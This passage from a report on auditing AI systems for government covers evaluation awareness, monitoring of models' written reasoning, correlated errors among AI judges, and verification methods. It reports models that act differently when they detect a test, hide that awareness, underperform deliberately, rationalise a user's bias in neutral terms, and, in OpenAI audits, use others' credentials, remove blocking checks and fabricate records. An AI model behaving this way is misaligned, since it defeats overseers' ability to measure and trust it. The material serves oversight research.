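*Debate* also has some theoretical support. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) cites a proof that, under idealised assumptions, debate can favour the truth even against a much stronger opponent, but real models may not meet those assumptions. Engels and colleagues warn that two advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. Elasky and colleagues used the same strong model for the answer and the critique in their experiment, which would be risky if that model had a hidden objective. They also chose problems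 whose answers a program could check, and they do not claim that a critic would help with more open questions.

### How well models recognise a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. A 2025 study reviewed in the paper reported scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents, but it used different transcripts, so the two sets of results do not show a trend.

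Some Chinese models have this ability too. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research found it in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

These scores depend on how researchers question the models. A fixed set of questions understated some models' AUROC by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model. They treat their result as an upper limit, because a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider on its own whether it is being tested. But a model could answer dishonestly, and their method would not detect this.

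Other studies count how often a model raises the possibility unprompted in its written reasoning, or look for signs of it in the model's activations. The table's 2025 figures come from the review by Li and colleagues. The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Those for Claude Mythos 5.2 come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post that quotes Anthropic's own report.

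| Model | What the researchers counted | Share | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Tests for scheming in which the model reasoned about being tested | Up to a third | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Awareness in written reasoning, by the end of training | 80% | 20% earlier in training |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Signs of awareness in the reasoning on simulated coding tasks | 9.6% | 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
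| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | The same in deception and sabotage tests by Apollo Research, with very high reasoning effort | 41.1% | 27.7% for GPT-5.5 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (2026) | Audits in which the activations linked awareness to a choice the model made | 43% | 35% for Mythos 5.1 |

The rows measure different things, so 43% for Claude and 9.6% for Astra do not show that Claude is more aware. Within each row, the later model or stage has the higher figure. In tests by Apollo, an outside organisation, Astra's share rose to 50.6% at the maximum reasoning effort. Apollo had three days for testing and concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, shows still more signs of awareness.

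### What awareness does to a test result

Awareness matters to an auditor only if it changes behaviour. Suppose a drafting assistant slants 10% of the briefings it treats as real and 1% of those it treats as tests, and it recognises 80% of an agency's tests. The agency will measure a rate of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

The true rate is 10% if the assistant never mistakes real work for a test. The agency could discard every test in which the assistant mentions being tested in its reasoning. But if the assistant recognises 80 of every 100 tests and mentions it in only half of those, 60 tests remain, including 40 that it recognised without saying so. The measured rate rises to 4%, still less than half the true rate.

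*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives early evidence of such an effect in a recent Claude model. In a setting that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. That fell to 7% when a sentence in the instructions said the setting was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the older Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment, tried the sentence in one setting and calls the results tentative.

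Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI researchers tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar cases from real use. Every model did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases.

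The models' guesses about the purpose of the test mattered more than recognising that it was a test. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, probably because it took the genuine warnings for a trick. The researchers matched tests and real cases only approximately, but an agency still cannot assume that a system behaves worse in real use than its test score suggests.

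Developers could do more to measure how awareness affects their models' behavior. cheema objects that Anthropic publishes how often awareness influences Mythos 5.2's choices but not in which direction or by how much. OpenAI partly checked this for Astra by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. An automated monitor gave 53% fewer serious warnings about Astra's actions than about GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, the reduction was about 57%. Awareness that the models expressed in their reasoning therefore does not explain Astra's better result, though unexpressed awareness still might.

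Replaying real work is also one of the better ways to make a test hard to recognise. OpenAI had another model compare each replay with the original record and pick the real one. It picked Astra's replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. A ministry could replay questions from its chatbot's logs in the same way. Replaying an agent's work is harder because the auditor must also simulate the software the agent uses. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that inconsistent responses from that software can show the agent it is being tested.

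An auditor with the model's weights could also alter the activations associated with awareness. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which this changed how models behaved in safety tests. An agency could run each test with and without the alteration and investigate any large difference. A model may also deliberately underperform in a test, and an auditor may be unable to distinguish this from a lack of ability from the results alone.

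### What written reasoning can reveal

Reading a model's reasoning often helps with both of the first two problems, because an auditor can follow the argument and may see whether the model thought it was in a test. In OpenAI's experiments, monitors that could read the reasoning detected misbehaviour much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions. Anthropic reported that the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 was a good guide to what the model then did.

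But OpenAI also found less evidence of misbehaviour in Astra's reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra often wrote less before acting, and much of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared reasoning of similar length. Astra can also do more without any written reasoning, which gives a monitor less to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

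A model's reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. OpenAI's researchers tested Astra on health questions designed to measure the influence of a patient's opinion. They found that the opinion changed the pattern of Astra's answers, while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. A model advising a minister might similarly adopt the minister's view and then give neutral-sounding reasons for it. An auditor who read only the reasoning would probably be satisfied. Running the same request with and without the minister's view could reveal the influence, whatever the model wrote.

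A model can also recognize that it is being tested without saying so. Anthropic reported significant evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 and added that the model did not always put it into words. An auditor should therefore treat a suspicious passage in the reasoning as a lead, but not take clean reasoning as proof that nothing is wrong. Auditors are also limited by what they can access. Even Apollo could not read GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and had to compare Astra with an older model.

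The record of an agent's actions is often firmer evidence than its reasoning. OpenAI found that highly destructive actions would usually be conspicuous enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the agent's reasoning. Subtler misconduct is harder to identify from actions alone, because a deliberate omission and an honest mistake can produce the same log.

### AI judges that make the same mistakes

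An agency that cannot read everything will have AI models judge other models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such judges favour models like themselves. They measured how similar two models are by how often their mistakes coincide. In its simplest form, the measure is

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

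"Agreement" here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so their expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

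Nine AI judges marked answers to 8,707 difficult questions without seeing the solutions. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen scored 41% and Llama 51%, so the judge ranked the two models in the wrong order.

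A judge model from a different company may not solve the problem. Goel and colleagues found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. The most capable judges an agency could buy may therefore be the most likely to overlook the same fault.

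Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. If *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* the correlation, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would provide the same information:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

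The result could never exceed 1/0.21, or about five, however many judges the agency added. In up to 28% of their comparisons, Hossain and colleagues would have declared one system significantly better only if they had ignored the shared errors.

Asking the same model repeatedly is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations above 0.94 within panels of a single Qwen3 model, so ten such votes provide barely more information than one. Mixing model families did not by itself make the errors independent. Using a fundamentally different kind of AI judge may not help either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), ordinary language models also made nearly all of that judge's confident errors.

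Some of the bias that AI models show towards their own work is shrinking. *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test in which researchers told Claude models that Claude had written the transcripts they were rating. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism. But the test measures only favouritism towards work labelled as Claude's. A model without that favouritism can still accept a false argument because it would have made the same mistake itself.

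### Using AI to find faults that people can confirm

AI auditors can still find faults that people would miss. OpenAI gave auditing agents a lot of computing power to look for misbehaviour in its models. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and fabricated records without telling the user. Elasky and colleagues also cite earlier research in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI sometimes invented problems.

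The shared errors matter less when an agency uses AI to look for faults than when it uses AI to clear a system. If an auditing agent reports that a chatbot invented a legal deadline, an official can look up the deadline, and a false report wastes only some time. But if an AI judge rates 10,000 answers harmless, nobody can confirm that without reading them. An agency should therefore test its AI judges on cases with known faults and have people check a random sample of the answers the judges approve, since people probably don't always make the same mistakes as the models.

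### Checks that need no equal ability

An auditor can test a welfare score with random investigations, and measure a chatbot's influence with a randomised trial, without understanding how either system works. Running the trial in the live service also avoids artificial tests that the system could recognise, because both groups consist of real users.

A simple program can verify every step of a formal proof, even if the program's users could never have found the proof themselves. Interactive proofs rely on questioning instead. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) applies this idea to conversations between a person and a model. The person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks, each of which has a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

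For example, suppose a supplier says its model can recognise forged passports that border officers cannot. An auditor has a genuine passport and a forged copy that the officers cannot tell apart, and secretly tosses a coin to decide which one to show the model. A model that is only guessing will be right half the time, so its chance of ten correct answers in a row is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

The auditor does not need the model's skill to confirm that the model has it. But the test covers only this type of forgery and does not prove that the model will use its skill honestly at the border.

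Government uses differ in how far such checks reach:

| Use | Check that needs no equal ability | What it leaves unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scores for welfare or tax | Compare scores with the results of random investigations | Whether the screening is justified at all |
| Benefit calculations | Recalculate a random sample from the legal rules | Rare errors outside the sample |
| Staff rotas and timetables | Have a program test every legal limit | Whether a better timetable existed |
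| Chatbots for the public | Run a randomised trial and count missing legal facts | Slow influence over many conversations |
| Agents that operate software | Record actions on a system they cannot alter | The reason for an action that was allowed |
| Policy drafts | Check the sources, the arithmetic and conflicts with existing law | Options and arguments the draft omits |
| Strategic advice | Score short-term forecasts once the outcome is known | Whether the recommended course was the best one |

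The last two uses are the hardest to audit. A ministry can verify every figure in a draft housing policy and still not know that the assistant left out the option that would have worked best. It could ask officials to list their own options before they see the draft, and an auditor could then check whether any are missing from it. This would not reveal options that no official had thought of, although finding such options is a main reason to consult a more capable system.

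Governments also make too few major strategic decisions for auditors to detect subtly bad advice statistically. Suppose decisions turn out well 70% of the time with sound advice and 60% of the time with subtly bad advice. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 350 decisions made with each kind of advice, according to the sample-size formula used for the tests of political slant. A foreign ministry that makes ten major decisions a year would need about 70 years to collect them. It would also have to agree on which decisions turned out well, and it could never observe what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

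Questioning the system more closely may not be enough. A minister who questions a single AI adviser is in what researchers call *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and a less able judge asks it questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites experiments in which people judging this way often made mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A second model could act as a critic, but the evidence that critics help comes from problems whose answers a program can check. A minister deciding whether to join a military alliance would have no such answer against which to test the adviser or the critic.
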